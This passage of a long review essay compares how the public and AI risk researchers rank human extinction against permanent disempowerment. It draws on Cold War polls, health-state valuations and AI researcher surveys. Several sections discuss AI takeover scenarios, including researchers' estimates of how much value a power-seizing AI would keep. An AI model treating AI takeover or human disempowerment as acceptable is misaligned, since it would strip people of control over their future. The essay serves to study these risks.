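That quarter of the population is about as large as the share of lay participants who chose the second difference in the plain version of Parfit's question (23% in Britain and 19% in the United States). The two groups may be the same people, but no published study seems to have put both questions to the same sample.

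Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found that appeals on behalf of future generations increased people's moral concern for them. When participants had to divide a fixed amount of concern, the appeals led them to give less to their own group and more to future people. The reminder in the salience version had a similar effect, and in both cases it is unclear whether participants changed their minds or gave the answer they thought was wanted.

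### People who are indifferent to the end, or welcome it

Some people don't see human extinction as a loss. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, a few called it good and about a quarter called it neither good nor bad. Taken literally, the neutral answer implies that extinction is better than a catastrophe that kills most people, which would make the second difference negative. But in the plain version of the 2019 experiment, only 12% of American and 17% of British participants departed from the expected ranking. The samples differ, but many people who gave the neutral answer probably don't mind humanity ending and would still object to a catastrophe that killed everybody.

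Polls about the end of the world can make this group look much larger. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups for *End of world beliefs are common*, and 28.9% expected the end within their lifetime (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*). They also asked who or what will cause the end, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see it more positively, as a step towards a better state, while nonreligious participants did not (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

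For many of these people, "the end of the world" does not mean extinction. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation (sometimes into a utopia) or the destruction of the Earth. Coleman and colleagues note that many religious traditions describe temporary upheavals, and cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected human extinction within 100 years. In a Pew Research Center survey, 10% of American adults thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Believers who look forward to his return are hoping for a better future, so it would be a mistake to count them as welcoming extinction.

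A person's religious beliefs may affect how she answers Parfit's question. If God would restore the world even after a war that killed everyone, or if the dead live on, then such a war might not end what she values. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies consistent with this. Someone who expects to live on only through other people has more to lose from extinction than someone who expects an afterlife.

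Billet and colleagues also found that participants who expected the end of the world to be good tolerated global risks more readily but gave more support to extreme action against them, which the researchers found puzzling. This may be partly because the extreme actions listed included overthrowing the government and the social order, as well as spending 10% of national income. Someone who looks forward to a new world might support the overthrow for its own sake. Participants who thought a divine force would bring about the end were less willing to support extreme action.

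### The size of the gap

Together these findings predict that most people will judge the second difference to be larger than the last 1.6 billion deaths alone would make it, but nowhere near a million times the first. The longtermist ratio depends on counting every future life in full, and the participants in these experiments lost interest in extra happy people well before the numbers reached ten billion. If people also value humanity's survival for its own sake, that value need not shrink with crowding or distance in time. The conference study suggests that people do value survival in this way, but nothing yet shows that they would count its loss as equal to 4.8 billion deaths, the amount needed for the second difference to exceed the first when a catastrophe kills 80% of people.

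An experiment could separate concern for future lives from concern for humanity's survival itself by giving participants Parfit's outcomes and varying how many people would live in the future. If participants care about future lives, more of them should say the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying is the greater one when a trillion people would follow than when ten billion would. If they care about survival itself, the number should matter little, and their answers should depend mainly on how long humanity would last and whether it would recover.

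The findings may also explain why a few added sentences changed so many answers in the 2019 experiments. If many people consider the lost future about as bad as a few billion deaths, the two differences they were comparing seem similar in size, and a reminder or a happier description of the future is enough to change which one they judge larger.

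## How people rank a permanent loss of freedom or control against death

None of the experiments on near-extinction asked about permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control. Pollsters and doctors were asking people to compare other kinds of lost freedom with death long before anyone polled the public about AI.

### Red or dead

People argued publicly about this comparison during the Cold War. Christianity Today (1958), an American evangelical magazine, cited a report that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to bring communist domination, which they preferred to the prospect of nuclear war. The magazine's writer thought this preference showed how far morals had declined, because it made physical survival the highest good.

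The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Russell and Toynbee were comparing two futures, while their critic was defending the idea that some things are worth dying for. A person can believe that life under a tyranny would be well worth living and still think it right to die resisting the tyranny. Someone who tells a pollster "I'd rather be dead" could mean either that life under tyranny would be worse than death or that submitting would be wrong.

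The best-known American figure comes from the Berlin crisis of 1961. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibition about Cold War civil defence, reports that 82% of Americans polled preferred a nuclear war to communism. The exhibition doesn't name the pollster or give the question, which is a serious gap because being willing to fight is different from preferring to die.

British answers from the same crisis were very different. Gallup asked people in Britain "Would you rather be Red than dead?", a question Time magazine called loaded. Time reported that 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Even if everyone who refused had favoured war, the British total for war would have been 69%, still well short of the American one. The British had less hope of surviving an all-out nuclear war, with only 3% rating their chances as good, and only one in eight thought Berlin was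 worth such a war.

Some of the American majority may also have given the safe answer, because it took some courage to tell an interviewer that you would rather live under communism. According to the same exhibition, Georgia made state employees sign a loyalty oath, and thousands of people faced charges of communist sympathies in 1954.

### What Americans expected a nuclear war to do

Most respondents behind the 82% figure were almost certainly not saying they preferred extinction to subjugation, because they did not expect the war to destroy the country, let alone the species.

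The evidence comes from *The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963), a study for the US Office of Civil Defense. Interviewers telephoned 3,514 people in eight American cities in December 1961, a few months after the Berlin crisis began, and asked whether they agreed with a series of statements. The table gives some of the answers and omits "don't know" responses.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Disagreed |
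|---|---|---|
| An attack would destroy morale so badly that nobody could rebuild the country | 11% | 85% |
| Law and order would return after a little while | 79% | 14% |
| Life afterwards would be such a savage struggle that it would not be worth living through | 27% | 66% |
| Almost everyone would die before the water was fit to drink again | 27% | 58% |
| War would destroy all food, so even people in shelters would soon die | 39% | 54% |

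The researchers warn that these figures don't support statistically rigorous projections to the whole country. They add that answers were surprisingly similar across the eight cities, and that national surveys with similar questions had found much the same.

People were far more pessimistic about their own prospects than about those of the United States. Seventy per cent expected bombs to fall on their own community, and 73% thought they could do nothing to protect themselves from the blast. Another common belief, held by 77%, was that fallout would kill them or make them ill even if the bombs fell elsewhere. Someone with these beliefs who chose war was accepting a high risk of dying so that a free country could survive. This is nearly the opposite of choosing extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy the freedom.

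In the terms of Parfit's question, most of these respondents were comparing communist rule with a catastrophe that leaves survivors who recover. But the last two rows of the table show that a sizeable minority expected something much closer to extinction. If 82% of these same people had preferred war, at least 21% (82 + 39 − 100) would have preferred war while believing that it would soon kill even those in shelters. This is only a rough bound, because the two surveys reached different people and some respondents will have agreed with a frightening statement without thinking it through. It still suggests that a real minority of Americans would have chosen something like annihilation.

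### Rule for certain, death only perhaps

War and communist rule also differed in how likely each was to ruin a respondent's own life, because the pollsters presented communist rule as certain, whereas respondents might have survived a war.

Suppose a man scores death as 0 and a life in peace and freedom as 1. If he thought only of his own welfare, he would prefer war to communist rule whenever his chance of surviving the war, multiplied by the quality of life afterwards, exceeded the value he put on life under communism. The table shows the point at which he would switch.

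| His chance of surviving the war | Life afterwards as good as before | Life afterwards half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | chooses war if life under communism is below 0.9 | below 0.45 |
| 50% | below 0.5 | below 0.25 |
| 10% | below 0.1 | below 0.05 |

A man who thought he had a 50% chance of surviving a war, and expected to recover fully if he did, could choose war over communist rule even if he valued life under communism at 0.4, on a scale where death is 0 and a normal life is 1. Choosing war would show that someone thought communist rule about as bad as death only if they were nearly sure the war would kill them.

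*The Gallup Brain* (Lyons) reports a Gallup poll taken several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which 5% of Americans thought their chances of living through an all-out nuclear war were very good, 37% thought them 50-50 and 52% thought them poor. If 82% still preferred war to communist rule, as in the earlier poll, at least a third of the public would have chosen war while rating their own chances as poor. These people's odds of survival explain little of their choice. They must have thought life under communist rule almost worthless, cared about the country more than themselves, or not believed that it would come to war.

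The last of these is quite likely, since 62% of people in the telephone survey thought a major war unlikely. Someone who hears "war or communism?" as "should we stand firm?" is weighing certain submission against a modest risk of war. Suppose death is worth 0 and life in freedom is worth 1. If standing firm carries a one in ten chance of a war that is sure to kill you, it is worth 0.9, and you would refuse to submit even if life under communism were worth 0.85.

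In that survey, 49% of respondents also favoured an American first strike if they became convinced that Russia would start a war, while 37% were opposed. People who answer this way still think of nuclear war as a war that one side might fight on better terms than the other.

### The same words twenty years later

Over the following decades Americans stopped thinking that. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that beliefs about nuclear war had hardly changed since 1945, with one exception. The share of people who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked about morale, food and transport after an attack. By the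 1980s they no longer expected to see the aftermath. "I hope I die with everyone else," one respondent said in a telephone survey.

*Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, concluded from opinion surveys that Americans now thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. Most still opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviets in black-and-white terms.

A pollster who repeated the 1961 question word for word in 1983 would therefore have offered people a different choice. "Nuclear war" had come to mean something much nearer to "everyone dies", and communist rule had perhaps come to seem less monstrous. Either change could have lowered the share choosing war, even if people still ranked freedom against life as they had before. Polls from that period do show a strong wish to avoid the choice. Fiske reports that 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons,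 with little difference between men and women or between rich and poor.

This applies to AI more directly than the Cold War percentages do. Survey phrases such as "AI takeover" and "losing control" are at least as ambiguous as "nuclear war" was, and respondents who think people could win a struggle against machines will answer differently from those who think it hopeless, even if they value freedom equally. The percentages transfer less directly because communist rulers were human and had a known record, and people could imagine life under them. Their rule in Eastern Europe also ended in 1989, within the lifetime of many people who had answered the polls, whereas permanent disempowerment by definition would never end.

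### States worse than death

The comparison is cleaner in medicine, because the death is certain and no enemy is involved. Health economists score how good or bad it is to live with a given illness so that they can compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They set full health at 1 and death at 0, and one of their standard tools is the time trade-off.

The interviewer describes a condition, such as constant pain and being unable to walk, and asks the respondent to imagine living with it for ten years and then dying. The respondent then says how many years of full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, a year in that condition is worth 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7, of a year in full health. The more years a person would give up to escape the condition, the lower its value.

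This method does not work for a person who would rather die at once than spend any time in the condition, so the interviewer instead asks them to compare dying immediately with living for ten years, the first part in the condition and the rest in full health. The interviewer varies the split until the two options seem equally good to the respondent.

Take a woman who settles on four years in the condition followed by six in full health. Write *v* for the value of a year in the condition. For her the ten years are worth exactly as much as being dead, so

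4*v* + 6 × 1 = 0, and *v* = −1.5.

Each bad year cancels out a year and a half of good health. Another respondent might accept only one bad year followed by nine healthy ones, which gives *v* = −9, and a few answers like that would dominate an average. Researchers therefore often rescale negative values so that none falls below −1, for example by dividing the healthy years by the full ten, which changes the woman's −1.5 to −0.6.

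People sometimes judge a state of life to be worse than death. In the 1990s, British researchers used the time trade-off method with about 3,000 members of the public to value the health states in the EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire. In the worst state, a person is confined to bed, unable to wash, dress or do any usual activity, in extreme pain, and extremely anxious or depressed. The British tariff values this state at −0.594, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

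Patients give similar answers to blunter questions. In a survey reported by Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern in 2016, more than half of older people in hospital with serious illnesses said that being incontinent, depending on a breathing machine or being unable to get out of bed was as bad as death or worse. These conditions mostly involve depending on others and losing command of one's own body, rather than pain, so they are the closest medical equivalent to a loss of control.

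The resemblance is limited because the EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, but not liberty. If AI systems kept someone fed, healthy and entertained but gave them no say in anything that mattered, their score would not fall. Medical values can therefore help in judging the harsher forms of disempowerment that Bales describes, but not disenfranchisement, where daily life might go on much as before. Anyone who thinks disenfranchisement is nearly as bad as death needs a reason other than how those lives feel to the people living them.

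Medical surveys also share a weakness with any poll about AI rule: most respondents are guessing about a life they have not lived. People with a serious disability commonly rate their lives higher than healthy people expect they would rate their own in the same position. If the same holds for life without control, polls taken beforehand will make disempowerment look worse than it would seem to the people living through it. Some would reply that someone content without control has still lost something, and that getting used to it is part of the loss. A survey can measure how many people take each side of this old dispute, but not which side is right.

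### Choosing for everyone

A patient who refuses a ventilator decides about one life, but some Cold War slogans extended that kind of choice to many. *I'd Rather Be…*, an essay on the arms race, compares two versions of a popular bumper sticker. "I'd rather be dead than red" describes a personal choice, while "Better dead than red" makes the choice for a nation or even the world. The essay adds that both sides may already have chosen death for the whole world by stockpiling nuclear bombs.

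McMahan (1986) discusses an argument about nuclear deterrence that recommends a policy if it makes nuclear war less likely, even if it makes Soviet domination more likely, as long as the second probability does not rise by much more than the first falls. The argument depends on an assumption about whether it is better to be red or dead. If that assumption only reflects whether the speaker would find life under Soviet rule worth living, McMahan thinks it is an "absurdly narrow" basis for judging policies by their consequences.

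It is narrow because other people's lives are at stake. A British government that acted on the preference of the 21% would have risked killing the 31% who told Gallup they would choose Red, as well as people in countries that had no part in the quarrel. A person who would rather die than live under AI rule has a claim to decide that for themselves, but the claim does not obviously extend to a neighbour who would rather live. The case for survival is therefore stronger when choosing for the species than when choosing for oneself, at least where the lives would be tolerable.

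The number of future people has a less predictable effect on the ranking. Suppose humanity lasts as long and has as many people with or without control, and score a free life at 1, as the health economists do. If a life under permanent AI rule is worth *v*, losing control destroys a share 1 − *v* of the future's value.

| Value of a life under AI rule | Share of the future's value lost | Against extinction |
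|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | much better |
| 0.5 | 50% | better |
| 0.1 | 90% | slightly better |
| −0.1 | 110% | worse |

A life valued at 0.1 is barely worth having, and one valued at −0.1 falls just short of that. Multiplied by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, this small difference determines whether survival or extinction is preferable, with enormous stakes either way. Surveys cannot measure the value of an imagined life nearly that finely.

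In the first row, a tenth of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁵, about 156,000 times the 6.4 billion deaths in a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Someone who accepts the longtermist sum should therefore regard even a mild, comfortable loss of control in which nobody dies as vastly worse than that catastrophe followed by a full recovery. Few members of the public seem likely to agree, given how quickly their interest in additional happy lives fades. The calculation is irrelevant to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. That person will ask what life under the machines would be like for the next few decades, which is the question the patients were answering.

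### What the public says about control and AI

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was early to ask the public who should be in control if superintelligence arrived. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the first 14,866 answers to its online questionnaire, which accompanied the book *Life 3.0*. The institute also asked whether respondents wanted superintelligence at all and which of the book's twelve scenarios for the coming millennia they preferred.

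Anyone could take part, so the respondents were mostly people interested enough in the subject to seek out the survey. The design is a bigger problem than the sample, because the survey asked who should be in control but not how much respondents valued control. Someone who wants humans in charge would give the same answer whether they considered the alternative an annoyance or a fate worse than death.

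The choice among scenarios comes closer, because the book's list includes both rule by machines and human extinction. In one scenario, a benevolent AI dictator runs society under strict rules that most people are happy with. In another, an AI keeps some humans like zoo animals, and they lament it. In a third, machines eliminate humanity. But Tegmark reports the scenarios people prefer, and hardly anyone's favourite is the zoo or extinction, so his results can't show which of the two people dread more. The survey could have shown this if the same respondents had ranked all twelve scenarios from best to worst.

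More recent polling mostly measures worry and support for regulation. In October 2025 the institute reported that three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, similar to the rules for medicines, rather than industry self-regulation. The 2026 Quinnipiac and YouGov polls asked about AI as a threat to human survival. Answers to such questions combine how bad people think an outcome would be with how likely they think it is. Someone could worry far more about losing control than about extinction because it seems more likely, even if they think extinction would be much worse. Another person might consider both equally terrible but worry more about extinction because only extinction seems plausible to them.

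"Losing control" is also harder to poll about than extinction, because control comes in degrees. Unless pollsters specify how much control is lost, some respondents will think of an algorithm that decides who gets a loan rather than machines that nobody can overrule.

### A question that would settle it

A useful survey would specify what the Cold War polls left open. Researchers might ask respondents whether it would be worse for humanity to die out painlessly this year or to live on for another 10,000 years under AI systems that make every important decision and that nobody will ever be able to switch off. The question would say that people under those systems will be about as healthy and happy as people are now. Possible answers would include "about equally bad" and "I can't compare them". Other respondents, chosen at random, would instead read that the lives will be dull, or miserable.

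Three variations on the question would do the most to explain people's answers. The first would replace the AI systems with a permanent human dictatorship, to test whether people object to machines or to powerlessness. The second would ask about the respondent's own next forty years without mentioning humanity, to separate what people choose for themselves from what they choose for the species. The third would give the survivors a stated chance, perhaps one in ten, of regaining control. People who choose survival only in that version do so because they hope to regain control.

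Researchers could also use the time trade-off to measure how much worse one outcome is than the other. Respondents would compare 10,000 years under AI rule with a shorter period of freedom followed by a painless end. Someone who finds 7,000 free years just as good values a year under AI rule at 0.7 of a free year. Someone who accepts 200 free years seems to value it at only 0.02, but may care little about anyone born after the year 2300. Researchers could check this by asking the same person to compare 200 free years with 10,000 free years. If the extra 9,800 years hardly matter to them, their low figure reflects how little they care about distant generations rather than how bad they think AI rule would be.

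Some respondents will refuse to rank the two outcomes. In an interview published by Foreign Policy In Focus, the interviewer asked a man named Ford whether world domination by Russians, communists or other supposed enemies would be worse than the death of all human beings. Ford did not know on what basis such a question would be "intelligible, much less answerable", and asked whether anyone actually faced that choice. Nearly half of Gallup's British respondents had declined to answer a simpler version of the question. A survey on AI should count such refusals and ask for the reasons, because thinking the two outcomes cannot be compared is different from thinking they are equally bad. A forced choice would hide both views.

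## How AI risk researchers compare lost control with extinction

### Two outcomes in one question

Most surveys of AI researchers don't compare lost control with extinction, because they put both outcomes into a single question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About half the respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

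These probability estimates do not show how bad respondents think either outcome would be. They also do not show how likely respondents think extinction is, because each estimate is the sum of the chances of the two outcomes. Someone who is sure that a takeover would kill everybody and someone who is sure that it would kill nobody could both answer 5%.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, lead researcher Katja Grace explains that the team was interested in scenarios that effectively end humanity, not only those in which every human dies. She lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations. She suspects that literal extinction accounts for a fairly small part of the total, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers seem to worry more often about something else.

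The word "similarly" also makes the probability estimate depend on a judgement of badness. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 2% chance and a comfortable but permanent loss of control an 18% chance. On that forecast, she should answer 20% if she thinks such a loss of control is about as severe as extinction, but 2% if she thinks it is much less severe.

AI Impacts gave slightly different versions to the other respondents. About a quarter were asked only about catastrophes that result from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, which had a median of 5%. The difference may only reflect people's tendency to round to 5 or 10, or the word "control" may have made disempowerment easier to imagine.

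People often leave out the second half of the question when they repeat the result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same omission, presenting 14.4%, the mean answer for the next 100 years, as a risk of extinction. A few lines later, it warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe.

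News reports from September 2026 also blur lost control with extinction. Under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a different outcome, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) does cover a warning about everyone dying.

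Kestin and Soares reused the joint wording at a Harvard event in March 2026, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after it. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The estimate covered two outcomes and the priority question covered only extinction, but we can't tell from the answers whether anyone noticed the difference.

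### Objections to the wording

Some AI researchers object to the AI Impacts survey for other reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. According to the article, respondents had to assume in some questions that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

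Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that a survey can show this without displacing other worries. In the FAQ, she adds that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so fear of extinction could have led few people to take part. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was also 5%.

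This is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the figure. It does not address van Erven's objection, which matters more for comparing the two outcomes. Respondents who are given no mechanism have to imagine one, and what they imagine largely determines whether the humans in their scenario are dead or merely powerless.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also criticise the AI Impacts survey, arguing that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most and let them answer in their own words. Of the 4,260 researchers in their analysis, 3,718 answered this question. Only 3% named existential risks, while 4% named alignment and control, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use.

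That is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because a person who gives catastrophe a 5% chance can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The slightly larger share for control doesn't show that respondents rank losing control above extinction, since that category includes unease about using AI for high-stakes decisions today. AI Impacts considers the other survey weaker because its results include only 4% of the people invited, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey.

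AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and later described the results as coming soon, but none seem to have appeared. Its latest figures are still those from 2023, which predate most of the advances of the past three years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. They could favour this because they fear extinction, lost control, or something else.

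### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more. The organisers acknowledge that people who attend such a summit have usually already concluded that the risks deserve attention.

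The figure is five times the AI researchers' median, but the two groups answered different questions. The summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and set a deadline. It also left out the requirement that disempowerment be as severe as extinction, so a mild but permanent loss of control counted in full.

Several respondents' comments show how differently they understood loss of control. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, "which may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third distinguished between losing control along with most human values and deliberately handing power to a successor species that keeps many of those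 values. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

The second of these respondents cares about whether human values survive. They would count a machine civilisation that had absorbed those values as a success, and a world of healthy people whose wishes carried no weight as disempowerment. Someone who cares about the people themselves would rank these two futures the other way round. The median of 25% includes answers from both kinds of respondent.

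An older survey suggests that specialists had long grouped extinction with lost control. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. In one scenario, humans become extinct "or otherwise permanently lose all influence over the future". In another, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses only some of its influence.

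The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. These researchers were evidently willing to treat a partial loss of influence as one way an existential catastrophe could happen, about as likely as the others. But Clarke and colleagues had put that scenario on the list themselves, and did not ask whether it would be as bad as the rest.

### Polls that ask for a ranking or a priority

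A set of quick polls, posted on an internet forum for effective altruists at the end of December 2025, came closer to asking for a ranking. Participants saw a scale of futures and chose the mildest one that they would still call "doom". It ran from a catastrophe of mass suffering through extinction to milder outcomes, including these:

- a thousand humans live on a space station forever;
- a disaster kills 10% of people, and AI takes control;
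- AI takes control without bloodshed and sets up a surveillance state, but human welfare otherwise rises rapidly;
- AI takes control without bloodshed and merely prevents rival AI systems and space settlement, while human welfare rises rapidly.

About 80% of the 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. The organiser disagreed because they thought barring humans from space would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-run future.

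Twenty-one volunteers is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from the forum's members, the share among all members could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%. The result is still surprising in a community where longtermism is common, and it conflicts with the usual definition of an existential catastrophe.

In other polls in the set, the median probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given human-level AI, was 15%. The median for disempowerment without such a catastrophe was also 15%. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of doom at 15% or 30%, depending on whether doom includes disempowerment.

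One participant rejected the scale, arguing that its middle steps could not last because people who are powerless, worthless to those in power and in the way "just end up dead". On that view there is little point in ranking disempowerment against extinction, because the first leads to the second. The organiser replied that humans have wiped out their close competitors but still make small efforts to preserve many species that are slightly in their way.

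In March 2025, members of the same forum had spent a week debating and voting on whether an extra person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures in which "we survive". They marked their positions on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and many explained their votes.

A footnote defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which is what Bostrom means by "humanity". By this definition, "we" would survive even if machines killed every human and then settled the galaxy. One voter ignored the footnote for this reason and agreed fairly strongly that preventing extinction should come first. Another accepted it and concluded that work on AI risk is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, "even if all the humans die". These two voters could have disagreed only about the definition and still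 voted on opposite sides.

The organisers considered counting a world of machines as survival only if the machines had moral value. A participant objected that people who disagreed about ethics would then also disagree about what counts as extinction.

Many votes also depended on what people thought they could achieve. One voter thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder, and another thought extinction was one of the few events whose effects would reliably last. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship a greater loss than extinction could therefore vote for preventing extinction. The vote measured where people thought extra effort would do the most good, which depends on how bad the outcomes are, but also on the odds and on how many people already work on each problem.

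The same is true of two rankings from the 2026 summit. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also asked people at the summit to rank nine causes, and 16 did. Concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth.

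MacAskill attached heavy caveats to his sample. He also thinks the community spends ten to a hundred times as much on AI safety as on the risk of a few people seizing power, so respondents may have wanted to correct that imbalance. Still, they did not rank biological risk near the top, even though it is the cause on the list most likely to end in extinction with nobody left in charge.

### What the definitions imply

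None of these surveys compares how bad the two outcomes would be, so the clearest evidence of how specialists rank them is in their arguments. Many specialists start from definitions that suggest an answer. Bostrom and Ord class both extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes, and they hold that preventing such catastrophes matters far more than preventing disasters from which humanity would recover.

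If two outcomes both count as existential catastrophes, one can be worse than the other, but only by a limited amount. Under Greaves's definition, an existential catastrophe destroys at least a set share of the future's expected value. If that share is 90%, extinction, which destroys all of the value, is at most 1.11 times as bad as the mildest existential catastrophe. If it is 50%, extinction is at most twice as bad.

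The limit works in one direction only, because a miserable enough future without control would still be worse than extinction.

Not every loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, either. If people under AI rule kept 60% of the value that a free humanity would have had, their loss would fall short of both thresholds, even if it were permanent. A writer who lists "permanent disempowerment" as an existential catastrophe without saying what life would be like assumes that it destroys most of what matters. The word "similarly" introduces the same assumption into the AI Impacts question.

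### Who shapes the far future

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued for that assumption. In an online exchange with Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, he said that extinction is unlikely after an AI takeover and would not be much worse than a full takeover with survivors. He cares mainly about what becomes of the universe's vast resources, which the machines would control after a takeover whether or not they kept some humans alive on Earth.

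Greenblatt guesses that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10% to 30% of the value that humans could have achieved with the same resources. He would be happier to hand the universe to aliens, who might achieve 50% to 90%. He considers extinction caused by AI close in badness to disempowerment, and probably less bad than extinction caused by an asteroid, largely because the AI systems would remain and might do something worthwhile. After an asteroid or a pandemic killed everyone, nothing would remain except the chance that intelligence evolves again.

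MacAskill has similarly argued that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one, since AI would spread to the stars in nearly every world where it disempowers humanity. He puts the chance that some event before 2100 stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at below 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the value of the future at above 50%.

Barnett disagrees that human control matters this much. Disempowerment, he says, means only that *Homo sapiens* is no longer in charge, and he sees no reason to draw the moral boundary around a species. He suspects that many effective altruists would let 90% of humanity die, for instance of ageing, to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. He thinks they would be valuing an abstract idea of the species far above actual lives.

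In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that killed 90% would cause 7.2 billion deaths, while a one-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 80 million expected deaths. The trade he describes is therefore worth making only for someone who considers the loss of the future worse than about 710 billion deaths. That figure is tiny compared with Bostrom's estimate of future lives but far higher than most lay participants' answers imply.

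Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed less than they seemed to. When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett valued aligned AI built tomorrow at 100%, aligned AI built in a century at 50%, and unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15%, though he had not thought about the figures much. These values imply that a takeover loses 85% of the value, which is within Greenblatt's range and well past Greaves's lower threshold. Greenblatt wondered whether only minor quantitative disagreements remained.

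Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about what to compare a takeover with. Barnett thinks a century of delay would lose half of everything he values, because he cares about the people, communities and values that exist now, and most of these will be gone in a hundred years even if humans stay in charge. Greenblatt thinks a delay would lose almost nothing if it made the outcome safer.

Barnett and Greenblatt also disagree about how far to trust AI systems. Barnett finds it bizarre to trust aliens more, because AI systems learn from human writing and people will try hard to align them with human values. Greenblatt cites Christiano's warning that comparing AI systems to children is no better than comparing them to corporations. An automated company might spread through space and do nothing more valuable than pursue some goal derived from profit.

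### The people alive at the time

Barnett's reasons for thinking disempowerment less terrible are also reasons for thinking extinction much worse than it. If the value lies in people alive today and their communities, a takeover that leaves them safe and prosperous preserves much of that value, while one that kills them destroys nearly all of it. Whether anyone survives is then the most important question about a takeover, whereas in Greenblatt's argument survival matters little.

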